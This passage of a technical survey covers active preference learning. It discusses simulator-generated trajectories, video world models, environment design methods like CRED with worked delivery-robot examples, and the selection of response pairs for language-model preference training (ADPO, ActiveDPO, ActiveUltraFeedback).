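Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight simulated walking and handling tasks. In checks on two tasks, with five runs each, removing the generated trajectories slowed early learning but hardly changed the final result, while removing the edited ones lowered the final success rate considerably. PRIMT generally came close to a system whose simulated rater used the true reward, and beat it on two tasks.

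AI judges gave all the answers in PRIMT, so the results do not show whether people would find the clips easy to compare. The edited trajectories would be a particular problem because they can contradict themselves. If an edit makes the gripper close late, the object should stay on the table, but the rest of the trajectory still shows the arm lifting it. Code that runs in a physics simulator can't produce such a contradiction.

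### Video models as simulators

Large video generators could remove the need to train a small simulator for each task. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that take actions as input and generate the video that should follow. The computation required is a serious obstacle, because many of these models build each clip by removing noise in dozens of passes, and searching for an informative clip means generating many candidates. Some recent methods cut the number of passes, in one case from 48 to 6.

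*Ctrl-World* (2025) applies an approach close to ReQueST's to robot arms. It perturbs the robot's actions to get varied behaviour, generates a video of each attempt, and has people judge whether the attempt succeeded. The robot then trains on the successes. The perturbations add variety but do not target what the system is unsure about.

Other work collects comparisons between generated videos to judge the video model. *WorldReward* (2026) gives two models the same conditions and trains a reward model on the matched clips. *WorldPhy* (2026) has annotators choose between two clips, or declare no preference, to check an automatic score for physical plausibility. A system that generates pairs of robot videos to learn what a user wants could reuse much of these methods, but it would first have to deal with the simulator's mistakes.

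### When the simulator is wrong

In the clips that Rahtz and colleagues simulated, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips degraded into a jumble of colours. If no red block was visible in the first frame, the simulator added some in arbitrary places. The improvement from more data levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories, and they suspected the network's design was the limit. Newer models have similar trouble with long clips. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) describes how errors build up when a video model generates each frame from its own earlier output. Short clips are therefore safer, even though raters can often judge longer ones more reliably.

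A larger λ does not help when the simulator is confidently wrong, because the realism term measures only how likely a clip is under the simulator. If the simulator has learned that hedges are passable, a drive through a hedge gets a high log p. Optimisation makes such errors more common in queries, because a clip can easily reach a high predicted reward by taking an impossible shortcut.

Raters then have to decide whether a route's feasibility should affect their choice. Suppose the delivery robot shows an imagined 0.5 km route that crosses 0.2 km of grass and passes through a hedge, and compares it with the paved detour of 1.5 km. Judging only by length and grass, the asphalt-averse user should choose the hedge route 65 per cent of the time, and the grass-averse user half the time. But an asphalt-averse rater might reject it because robots can't drive through hedges. The reward model has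 no feature for impossibility, so the rejection counts as evidence of a dislike of grass, and the probability that the rater is asphalt-averse drops from 50 to 41 per cent. Every rater who rejects the route because of the hedge adds to the same error, so collecting more answers will not cancel it.

Raters may also prefer a synthetic trajectory that is physically impossible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which one imagined run reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall and another takes seven steps to go round it. A rater who is asked which run is better at the task may well pick the faster one, and a neural reward model can then learn to reward going through walls. The agent plans with the same simulator that generated the runs, which wrongly predicts that it can pass through the wall.

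Instructions to raters can also make labels reflect flaws in the picture. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to sketch a reward of zero when a clip was too blurred to follow, to treat a half-visible apple as absent, and to treat one that vanished and came back as a new apple. These rules are a sensible way to keep answers consistent, but they make the labels depend on how well the simulator drew the apple. The agent's predicted rewards fluctuated as apples shimmered, and in some runs this led it to choose badly. The researchers thought the simulator was probably the main cause of the reward model's mistakes, although inconsistent sketching may have contributed.

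An agent can learn from clips made by a flawed simulator. When Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained their driving simulator on 25 recordings instead of 600, it could barely reproduce a bend. The agent still drove fairly well, because the clips taught it to stay on the road and off the grass. With 10 recordings, the agent could no longer plan. The reward model also depended on how things looked. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both at once made driving much worse.

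Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking raters which of two clips is more physically realistic. People can usually tell that solid objects do not pass through each other, even if they could not demonstrate the task. Their method trains the simulator on the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's log-probability in place of its reward.

Each answer gives little information about something as complicated as a simulator. Training one from scratch took around a million comparisons to match the accuracy achieved with 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer, especially when the questions were about places where an ensemble of simulators disagreed. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers to such questions raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 88 to 97 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for questions about random places.

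The rater in these tests was a program that knew the true physics, and each clip lasted a single step. Ensemble disagreement would also miss any error that all the simulators share, such as modelling hedges as passable.

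## Designing new environments for comparisons

Most of the methods so far keep the map fixed and look for the best comparison it allows. But the map determines which features can differ between routes. If the delivery robot's town has no gravel, or a fence surrounds the park, no pair of routes can test how much the user minds gravel or grass. The positions of objects on a table similarly limit the comparisons available for a robot arm carrying coffee. If the laptop lies right beside the phone, the arm passes over both or neither. Moving the phone half a metre would let the arm pass over only one of them.

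In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an engineer tests a robot's reward function only in places without lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so the engineer can't tell from the tests which one the robot has, and the robot later drives into lava.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version, which amounts to applying the earlier rank test to whole environments. If adding a second environment with the same true weights would raise the rank, even unlimited feedback in the first environment leaves some wrong weights that feedback in the second could rule out.

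They also measured how much the choice of environment matters, using grid worlds with lava. A program that knew the true reward picked environments, and feedback within them, that together ruled out as many wrong reward weights as possible. A second program spread the same number of queries at random. On ten layouts that neither program had used, agents trained on the chosen comparisons behaved almost perfectly, while those trained on random comparisons had noticeable regret. The two programs used about the same number of environments, 7.5 and 7.9 on average, so the gain came from which environments and pairs they used. The two trajectories in a random pair seldom differed in whether they touched lava, the feature with the largest weight. The experiment doesn't show how to choose environments in practice, because a real learner doesn't know the true reward.

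### Learning from incentives, rewards and demonstrations

Researchers were changing people's environments to learn their preferences before anyone applied the idea to comparisons. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) considered someone who wants to influence another person's behaviour, such as a teacher who can hand out gold stars. The teacher guesses the student's reward function and offers incentives that would produce the desired behaviour if the guess were right. If the student does something else, the teacher rules out that guess and every other reward function that fails to explain the response. Zhang and Parkes used observed behaviour as feedback rather than direct questions because people may find questions hard to answer and have no obligation to take part.

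*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, extended this from incentives to other limited changes, such as rearranging a website. They proved that if there are finitely many possible preferences, the process finds a nearly optimal change within a bounded number of rounds. It can stop while several reward functions are still possible, because the goal is to influence behaviour, not to learn the reward exactly.

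In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), an engineer gives feedback by writing a reward function, choosing weights that make a simulated car behave well in the scenes tested so far. The program treats those weights as evidence about what the engineer wants, without assuming that they will work elsewhere. It then draws a random set of new scenes, with other cars and traffic cones in different places, and shows the engineer the one with the highest expected information gain. The engineer revises the weights, and the process repeats.

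He and Dragan compared their method with showing random scenes and with showing the scenes that looked hardest, where cars and cones were closest. With simulated engineers, their method found better rewards than either alternative. In a study with 14 robotics experts, it led to the fewest violations of basic rules, such as staying on the road. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. For example, one scene with only two other cars on a nearly empty road led to a crash.

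Kleine Buening and colleagues used expert demonstrations as feedback and chose environments by regret. For each candidate environment, their method finds the behaviour with the lowest average regret under the current belief. It then picks the environment where this lowest average regret is highest. Suppose the delivery robot's user is equally likely, under the current belief, to be averse to asphalt or to grass. With the paved detour C open, either type of user would prefer C, so the regret is zero. With C closed, the behaviour with the lowest average regret is taking road B. Its regret is 1.1 points for an asphalt-averse user and zero for a grass-averse user, for an average of 0.55. The method would therefore close the detour before asking for a demonstration.

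In a maze with three goals, Kleine Buening and colleagues located all three after watching an expert twice in each of three chosen mazes. If the regret falls to zero in every available environment, the average reward function under the belief is guaranteed to produce the best behaviour in all of them, even if some of its details are wrong.

A demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison, because it implies that the chosen route beats every alternative from the same starting point. In one grid world, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than five comparisons. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more, because they can also rank two bad routes or routes with different starting points.

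### How CRED builds a query

CRED (counterfactual reasoning and environment design), by Tung and colleagues, designs environments for comparisons. It combines an outer search for a good environment with an inner search for a good pair of trajectories in a given environment.

The inner search goes through four steps:

1. Draw a number of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. Keep a smaller set that point in very different directions.
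3. For each one, plan the best trajectory as if those were the user's true weights.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and return the best pair.

Step 2 compares the directions of weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The asphalt-averse weights (−1, −2, −5) have a similarity of 0.70 with the grass-averse weights (−1, −5, −2) and 0.999 with (−1, −2.2, −4.8). Planning with either vector in the second pair would probably produce the same route, so dropping one saves planning time. If ten weight vectors remain, step 4 has only 45 pairs to score.

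Every trajectory in a CRED query is the favourite of some plausible user, as in the maximum regret method of Wilde and colleagues. This avoids searching directly over all possible trajectories, because such a search often stops at a local maximum. But CRED can miss an informative comparison between two trajectories that nobody would choose.

The outer search looks for the environment parameters θ whose best pair is most informative:

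max over θ of [ max over pairs (A, B) possible in θ of information gain(A, B; θ) ]

No formula says how the information gain changes with θ, and each evaluation requires a full inner search. CRED therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is slow to evaluate. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the environments tried so far. For any untried environment, the model predicts the information gain, μ(θ), and how uncertain that prediction is, σ(θ). The program next tries the environment with the highest value of

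μ(θ) + κσ(θ)

A larger κ makes the search favor maps whose predicted values are more uncertain. Suppose the model predicts 0.30 bits for one untried map, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.20 bits for another, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With κ = 2, the values are 0.40 and 0.50, so the program tries the second map. With κ = 0.5, they are 0.325 and 0.275, so it tries the first. After a fixed number of tries, the rater sees the best pair found, drawn in its own environment. The rater's answer updates the belief, and both searches start again for the next query.

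Bayesian optimisation works poorly with hundreds of parameters. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) describe an earlier version of the method that had to choose the terrain of 225 grid squares. They trained a neural network to compress each map into a short list of numbers, then searched over those numbers. The 2026 version does the same for the tabletop, compressing the positions of seven kinds of object on a 4-by-4 grid into 20 numbers.

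### One query for the delivery robot

The three routes from the start of the report are A across the park (1.0 km, of which 0.4 km is grass), B along the road (0.9 km, of which 0.4 km is asphalt) and C, the paved detour (1.5 km). The robot assigns equal probability to the user being asphalt-averse or grass-averse. Both types of user like C best, so the inner search plans C twice, and comparing C with itself has an information gain of zero. Comparing A with B would give 0.22 bits, but neither type of user likes A or B best while C is open.

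The outer search now tries other surfaces. The table shows four maps it might evaluate.

| Surfaces on the map | Asphalt-averse user's best route | Grass-averse user's best route | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | C | C | 0 |
| All three routes fully paved | B | B | 0 |
| 0.5 km of C becomes grass | A | B | 0.22 |
| 1 km of C becomes grass, A is all grass, B is all asphalt | A | B | 0.68 |

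On the last map, the asphalt-averse user scores A −3.0 and B −5.4, so picks A 92 per cent of the time. The grass-averse user scores them −6.0 and −2.7 and picks A only 4 per cent of the time. If the rater picks A, the probability that the rater is asphalt-averse rises from 50 to 96 per cent. If the rater picks B, it falls to 8 per cent.

The robot can then use the updated belief to plan on the real map, even though the rater judged routes on an imaginary one. But this works only if the rater would weigh grass against asphalt the same way on both maps.

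### Results with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated domains. In each, they created ten users with very different weights by drawing 1,000 random weight vectors, grouping them into ten clusters and taking the cluster centres. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values, so a score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

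| Domain | What users care about | What CRED can change | Final correlation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Side of approach, landing speed | Wind | 0.998 | Above 0.95 within 4 queries |
| Tabletop | Objects the coffee passes over, path length | Object positions | 0.979 | Above 0.95 within 10 queries |
| Navigation | Surfaces, path length | Surfaces along the shortest route | 0.906 | About 16 queries |

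The experiments compared CRED with two methods that kept the environment fixed. One generated trajectories from random actions and chose pairs by information gain. The other, modelled on the 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues, trained an agent on the average of the current belief and made it act at random a quarter of the time. CRED had the highest final accuracy in all three domains. The average-belief method levelled off at a correlation of about 0.6 and stopped finding informative queries after roughly eight. Its trajectories are variations on a single best guess, so its pairs seldom contrast the favourites of different plausible users.

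Tung and colleagues tested whether CRED needed both of its parts by removing them one at a time. One version kept the counterfactual trajectories but left the environment fixed. The other designed environments but had the average-belief agent act in them. Both learned more slowly than CRED or ended up less accurate.

The 2025 version tested how much reward the robot lost in environments it had not asked about, which is closer to what a user would notice. The test grid worlds had different mixes of terrain from the training map. In the street tests, the robot trained on an artificial network of only 12 streets and was then tested on a real map with a radius of 500 metres. The table gives the average loss compared with a robot that knew the true reward.

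| Method | Grid worlds | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Counterfactual trajectories, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Average-belief agent | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Average-belief agent, designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |

Neither component on its own beat random trajectories. As with routes A, B and C, planning for different users doesn't help if they would all prefer the same route on the map, and a map on which users would disagree doesn't help if the trajectories don't reflect that disagreement. CRED's advantage was statistically significant in the grid worlds but not on the street map, where every method already did well.

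### Random environments as an alternative

Domain randomisation, which draws environment parameters at random, is a much simpler way to vary the scene. Engineers often train reinforcement learners this way. A useless random environment wastes only a little of such an agent's computing time, but in preference learning it uses up one of the rater's answers.

In the 2026 experiments, Tung and colleagues gave random sampling as many environments as Bayesian optimisation evaluated. One version used CRED's counterfactual trajectories in random environments, which is the most direct test of the outer search. It did worse than CRED in all three domains. The average-belief agent in random environments also did worse.

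Random trajectories in random environments did worse than CRED in the first two domains but about as well in navigation. Tung and colleagues attribute the navigation result to the random trajectories not having to reach the customer. One trajectory might cover a kilometre of grass and another a kilometre of asphalt. Under a linear reward, this comparison is highly informative, yielding 0.72 bits for our two users. A simulated rater answers it as readily as any other, but a person has to decide which of two failed deliveries is better.

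Results with demonstrations are also mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from 50 expert demonstrations, which came from a single environment, from several random ones, or from several chosen by regret. The table shows the agents' scores in new environments, scaled so that an expert scores 100 and a random agent scores 0.

| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
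|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, variety alone produced the whole improvement, and the small differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. Choosing environments carefully helped in the maze and on Swimmer. Random wall placement can be especially wasteful. In a simpler version of the maze task, some random mazes left the expert with no way to reach a goal, so the demonstrations there provided no information. A designer who lacks the compute for CRED's nested search, which plans many trajectories for every environment it considers, might therefore start with random environments and discard the impossible ones.

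### The user study

Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people from their university campus for a study of the tabletop and navigation tasks. Each person answered six queries per task under three conditions: CRED, the average-belief agent in a fixed environment, and random trajectories in random environments. The interface drew each trajectory as arrows over a picture of the scene. The table gives medians.

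| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average-belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with intended reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with intended reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure except accuracy on the tabletop task, where its advantage over random trajectories and environments was not significant despite the wide gap between the medians. CRED and the random method both had a few outliers on that task, perhaps because some participants did not follow the instructions. Tung and colleagues report on their project page that CRED significantly outperformed both alternatives, without mentioning this exception.

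People rated random trajectories as harder to compare than CRED's, which all reach the goal and each make sense under some set of preferences. These ratings support the explanation for the navigation result in simulation.

A correlation of 0.78 after six answers still allows serious mistakes. If all the features varied independently over equally wide ranges, the correlation between two linear rewards would equal the cosine similarity of their weights. The rewards of the asphalt-averse and grass-averse users, who make opposite choices between the park and the road, would then have a correlation of 0.70. This comparison is rough because the real feature ranges came from sampled trajectories, but it suggests that some participants' robots would have chosen the wrong surface fairly often.

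The study also doesn't show how much the designed environments contributed, because CRED differed from the random condition in both its trajectories and its environments. Separating the two effects would take a fourth condition with counterfactual trajectories in random environments. Tung and colleagues included that condition only in the simulations, and limited the study to three conditions to avoid tiring the participants.

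Participants also did not express their own preferences. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that grass might use more energy. This gave the researchers a known reward to compare the results with, but the instructions did not specify the trade-offs. Participants could not have known that, under the intended weights, a kilometre of asphalt is worse than two kilometres of grass but better than three. Some of the measured error may therefore come from participants interpreting the instructions differently. People might find their own preferences easier to apply because they know what they want, or harder because they have never had to decide.

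### Choosing the features and the formula in advance

CRED can vary only what its designers made adjustable and learn only about the features they listed. If some users dislike narrow alleys and no feature measures width, nothing leads CRED to design a map that tests for this. Resurfacing may also send one of the routes down an alley, and the robot will attribute the user's dislike of the alley to its surface. The simulated users could not reveal this problem because their rewards used exactly the features that CRED was learning about.

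Designed environments tend to exaggerate differences, which can mislead a robot that learns a linear reward. Suppose the user's penalty for crossing g kilometres of grass is 2g² points, because long stretches clog the wheels. Queries about one-kilometre stretches would teach the robot a penalty of 2 points per kilometre. For a 200-metre lawn, it would predict a penalty of 0.4 points when the true penalty is 0.08. It would then take a 300-metre paved detour to avoid a lawn the user would have been happy for it to cross. Asking about typical distances as well would expose the error, but only if the model could represent a curve. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues replace the linear formula with a Gaussian process, which can represent one. They warn that less structured reward models can need a very large amount of data.

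Raters must also notice what the program has changed. Someone who has already seen the map five times may miss that part of the detour is now grass. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that adds an explanation to each query, pointing out the features it is trying to learn about. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the learned rewards, and they helped even more when the robot also aimed its queries at features that earlier teaching had covered poorly. CRED could produce such explanations easily, since it already has the data on which surfaces differ between the two routes.

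### Whether a preference carries over to another scenario

This approach assumes that the user's true reward function is the same in every environment, as Tung and colleagues state in the 2025 version. Otherwise, the robot could not use an answer about an imaginary map to decide what to do on the real one. The tests on new maps do not check this assumption, because each simulated user kept the same weights throughout. The user study does not check it either, because its participants had fixed instructions.

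Real preferences often depend on circumstances. Suppose the user minds asphalt because of the traffic. They would accept a detour of up to 1 km to avoid a kilometre of asphalt on a quiet street, and up to 9 km to avoid it on a busy one. The robot has no feature for traffic, so if its queries mix the two kinds of street, it might settle on a penalty of 5 points per kilometre. It would then take a 3 km detour around a quiet street the user would have let it use, and stay on a busy street when the user would have preferred a 7 km detour. More queries would make the robot more certain of a penalty that is wrong for both kinds of street.

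One solution is to use different preferences in different settings. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that always keeps its distance from people, and also slows down near them in an office, takes short routes in a home kitchen and avoids glass bottles in a supermarket. But if each setting needs its own weights, a rater's answer in one no longer helps to learn the weights for the others, and much of the benefit of designing new environments disappears.

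*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps more of that benefit by separating the user's preferences from the effect of context on how much each feature matters. In the paper's example, a robot in a kitchen can pass over a cold stove but should stay well away from a hot one. The user cares equally about safety in both cases, but the importance of the distance to the stove depends on its heat. The method first learns how the context affects each feature, then learns a single set of weights on the adjusted features.

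To learn the first part, the method shows the user two scenes, and the user says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the user can call them equal. In simulations with one context-dependent feature, the method started with 100 of these questions. With 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons after that, its rewards were up to 15 per cent more accurate than those of methods that had used their first 100 questions to learn general preferences.

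Twelve people then taught the method how the sharpness of a utensil should affect the robot's distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. They judged that the adjusted features matched their wishes significantly better than the original ones, with little further improvement after 50 questions. For distance from a person, six wanted broadly the same pattern and the other six described five different ones, so a designer can't safely write one rule about context for everybody.

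Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose their scenes at random, and in simulation the method sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. They suggest choosing the questions actively. CRED's outer search could do this if the designers made the stove's heat an environment parameter. For the delivery robot, the designers could replace the asphalt feature with two, one for quiet streets and one for busy ones, and let the search vary the traffic. Each added circumstance adds weights to learn, and the designers still have to guess which circumstances matter.

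Designed environments can also test whether the model's feature list is complete. The program can put the same two routes on two maps that differ only in something the model leaves out, such as traffic. The feature difference between the routes is then identical on both maps, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same share of answers for each route. If users choose the asphalt route much less often when the street is busy, the feature list is incomplete. CRED scores queries on the assumption that its model of the user is right, so it would not select queries for this test, and a designer would have to set some aside.

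## Choosing prompts and response pairs for language models

A prompt, like the delivery robot's street map, determines which behaviours are possible and how they can differ. A response corresponds to a route, and sampling another response corresponds to simulating another trip. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the prompt is the state and the response is the action, so the feature difference ψ is the features of one response minus those of the other. A sampled response is the model's real behaviour, not a prediction of it, so text avoids the errors that a learned simulator can introduce in robotics.

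Building a query involves three choices: which prompts to use, which models should respond to them, and which two responses to show the rater. Most of the methods below focus on the third choice. Even 1,000 prompts with 30 responses each give 435,000 pairs to choose from.

Developers can also choose which rater judges each comparison. Liu and colleagues review methods that select the rater and the comparison together, using a separate reliability β for each rater. The Fisher information from an answer is then β² · p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ. When two responses have equal reward, a rater with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. When the reward gap is 3, the more reliable rater provides only about a fifth as much as the other, because that rater almost always gives the expected answer. Under this model, the most reliable raters should therefore get the closest pairs.

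### A language model as its own reward model

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's probability as the reward:

r(x, y) = c · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before preference training, and c is a constant. The full formula has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Suppose c is 0.1, and training has made response A ten times more likely and response B ten times less likely. The reward gap is then 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.3) = 0.46, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater will pick A 61 per cent of the time.

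Training adjusts the model to better predict the raters' choices, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A labelled pair therefore provides both evidence about what people want and examples for the model to learn from. The examples can be valuable even when the label is easy to guess.

### Asking only when the prediction is close

A simple way to save labels is to ask only when the model can't predict the answer. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, go through a dataset in batches and compute the predicted reward gap for each pair:

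|r(x, A) − r(x, B)|

In their method, ADPO, a rater labels the pair if the gap is below a threshold Γ. Otherwise the model trains on its own prediction as though a rater had given it. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and the label counts make the rule clear.) With Γ = 1.5, a rater labels every pair in which the model gives both responses at least an 18 per cent chance of winning. This is predictive entropy with a cut-off, and it has the same flaw as predictive entropy.

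Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on a dataset of about 62,000 prompts with two responses each. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Close pairs only | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
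| Close pairs, plus the model's own predictions for the rest | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO beat ordinary DPO with about half the labels, but the choice of pairs does not seem to be the reason. Ordinary DPO had nearly reached its final score after 35,700 labels without selecting pairs. Training only on the close pairs did slightly worse than ordinary DPO did at that point, so the improvement came from adding the model's own predictions. Almost all of the improvement was on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 41.9 to 45.5. On the other five, ADPO averaged 61.7 and ordinary DPO 62.0. Ji and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences this small may be noise.

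Lowering the threshold to 1.0 cut the number of labels to 16,000, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 27.9 before preference training to 20.4 afterwards. Relying too heavily on a model's own predictions can evidently make the model worse.

Ji and colleagues also prove that the number of labels a related algorithm needs doesn't grow with the number of prompts. This number grows with the number of features and shrinks as the gap between the best and second-best responses widens. The guarantee does not cover ADPO, because the related algorithm assumes a linear reward and measures uncertainty differently.

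### Choosing pairs unlike those already labelled

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure uncertainty with gradients. The gradient of a response's reward lists how much the reward would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. With a linear reward, the gradient is just the list of features, so the difference between two gradients plays the part of ψ. Call this difference g. The selection score is

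√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already chosen. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and V had 100 for the first, 1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. A new pair with g = (1, 0) would score 0.1, and one with g = (0, 1) would score 1. The method therefore prefers pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not.

This score is the square root of ψᵀΣψ from the earlier approximation for information gain, ½ · p(1 − p) · ψᵀΣψ, with V⁻¹ in place of Σ. It leaves out p(1 − p), so it doesn't favour near-ties.

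A gradient over billions of parameters is too large to store for every response. Lin and colleagues therefore compute gradients only for the parameters of a small add-on to the model. They compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. They also scale every gradient to magnitude 1, because response length affects the magnitude. They state in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients and in another that longer responses have larger ones. Scaling removes the bias in either case, and it improved results on one of the two datasets.

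They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, with two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the dataset and generate three responses to each with the current model, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. Choose 50 pairs, updating V after each choice so that the batch doesn't fill up with similar pairs.
3. Label them with a reward model that had been trained on human preferences.
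4. Train the language model on the labels with DPO and start again.

ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher average reward than random selection or two other selection methods. Lin and colleagues show the gains only in plots, and with Llama-2 the methods finished about level on one task. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the responses, so the results measure how quickly each method raised that model's scores, not whether people would prefer the responses.

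One of the competing methods, published by William Muldrew and co-authors in 2024, selects pairs with a large predicted reward gap. With Llama-2, it did well in the first round but then did worse than random selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that early in training, a large predicted gap is often a mistake that a label can correct. Later, as the predictions improve, a large gap usually means that the model already ranks the pair correctly.

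In a separate experiment, two versions of Gemma-2B were trained on different examples and then given the same three sets of comparisons. The set that helped one version most helped the other least. A dataset chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Near-ties with a guarantee

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) pursue the more limited goal of correctly predicting the preferred response for every pair in a fixed pool. This doesn't require an accurate estimate of every reward gap. If the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, the first response is almost certainly better, and another label would be wasted. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either response could be better.

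Their greedy method picks the pair with the highest value of

D − |estimated gap|

where D is the margin of error. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the method asks about the second. A method that looked only at the margin of error would ask about the first.

Zhao and Jun show how large the difference can be with an example of d pairs, each depending on a separate weight, so that an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. One pair has a small reward gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Up to constants and logarithms, asking about the pair with the widest margin of error requires d/ε² labels, because this method spreads labels almost evenly across the pairs. The greedy method requires d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels.

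They also give a more complicated algorithm with a bound on the number of labels for any pool. The leading term of the bound depends on

ρ* = min over allocations of [ max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap / true gap²) ]

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs. One term makes the bound large when some pair has a small gap and labels on the other pairs give little information about it. No reliable method could improve on this term by more than a constant factor, which depends on the largest gap in the pool. The bound's other terms can dominate in practice.

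The theory assumes a linear reward, Bradley-Terry noise and no exact ties. If raters are indifferent between two responses, the margin of error and the estimated gap will both shrink, so the greedy method may keep using labels on a comparison where neither response is preferred.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which people compared chatbot responses. They kept the language model Gemma 2 fixed and fitted a linear reward to its internal features, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy method predicted held-back preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Its score combines a term from D-optimal design, which spreads the labels to reduce overall uncertainty about the reward's weights, with a term from choosing the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest. On its own, D-optimal design did well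 early but then improved slowly, while choosing the closest pairs did badly early and then almost caught up.

Choosing the pairs with the closest predictions is not enough. In a simulation with 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties, and the two responses differed in almost the same way in all 40. This method used most of the labels on those pairs and left the other weights uncertain.

Zhao and Jun generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used each reward model to pick the one with the highest predicted reward. Two larger reward models generally scored these picks higher when the reward model that made them had been trained on pairs chosen by the greedy method, though some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the rewards, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve a language model.

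### Wide gaps from a varied pool

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison of selection methods, recommends nearly the opposite of choosing near-ties. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each generate one response to a prompt. An ensemble of small networks predicts the reward for every response, with lower and upper bounds. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, an AI judge labels them, and the ensemble retrains after every 64 prompts.

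Several of the rules come from research on duelling bandits, in which a program repeatedly picks two options, learns which one wins, and tries to find the best option without choosing too many poor ones. Two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for a large difference in quality. Suppose a prompt has four responses with these predicted rewards:

- Response 1: 2.0 ± 0.2
- Response 2: 1.8 ± 0.2
- Response 3: 0.0 ± 1.2
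- Response 4: −1.0 ± 0.5

| Rule | How it picks a pair | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Widest range for the probability that one response beats the other | 3 and 4 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draws rewards at random within the bounds, twice, and takes the highest each time | 1 and 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its toughest opponent | 1 and 2 |
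| DRTS | The highest reward in one random draw and the lowest in another | Usually 1 and 4 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest value of one response's upper bound minus the other's lower bound | 1 and 4 |

For DeltaUCB, the best value in the example is 2.2 − (−1.5) = 3.7, from responses 1 and 4.

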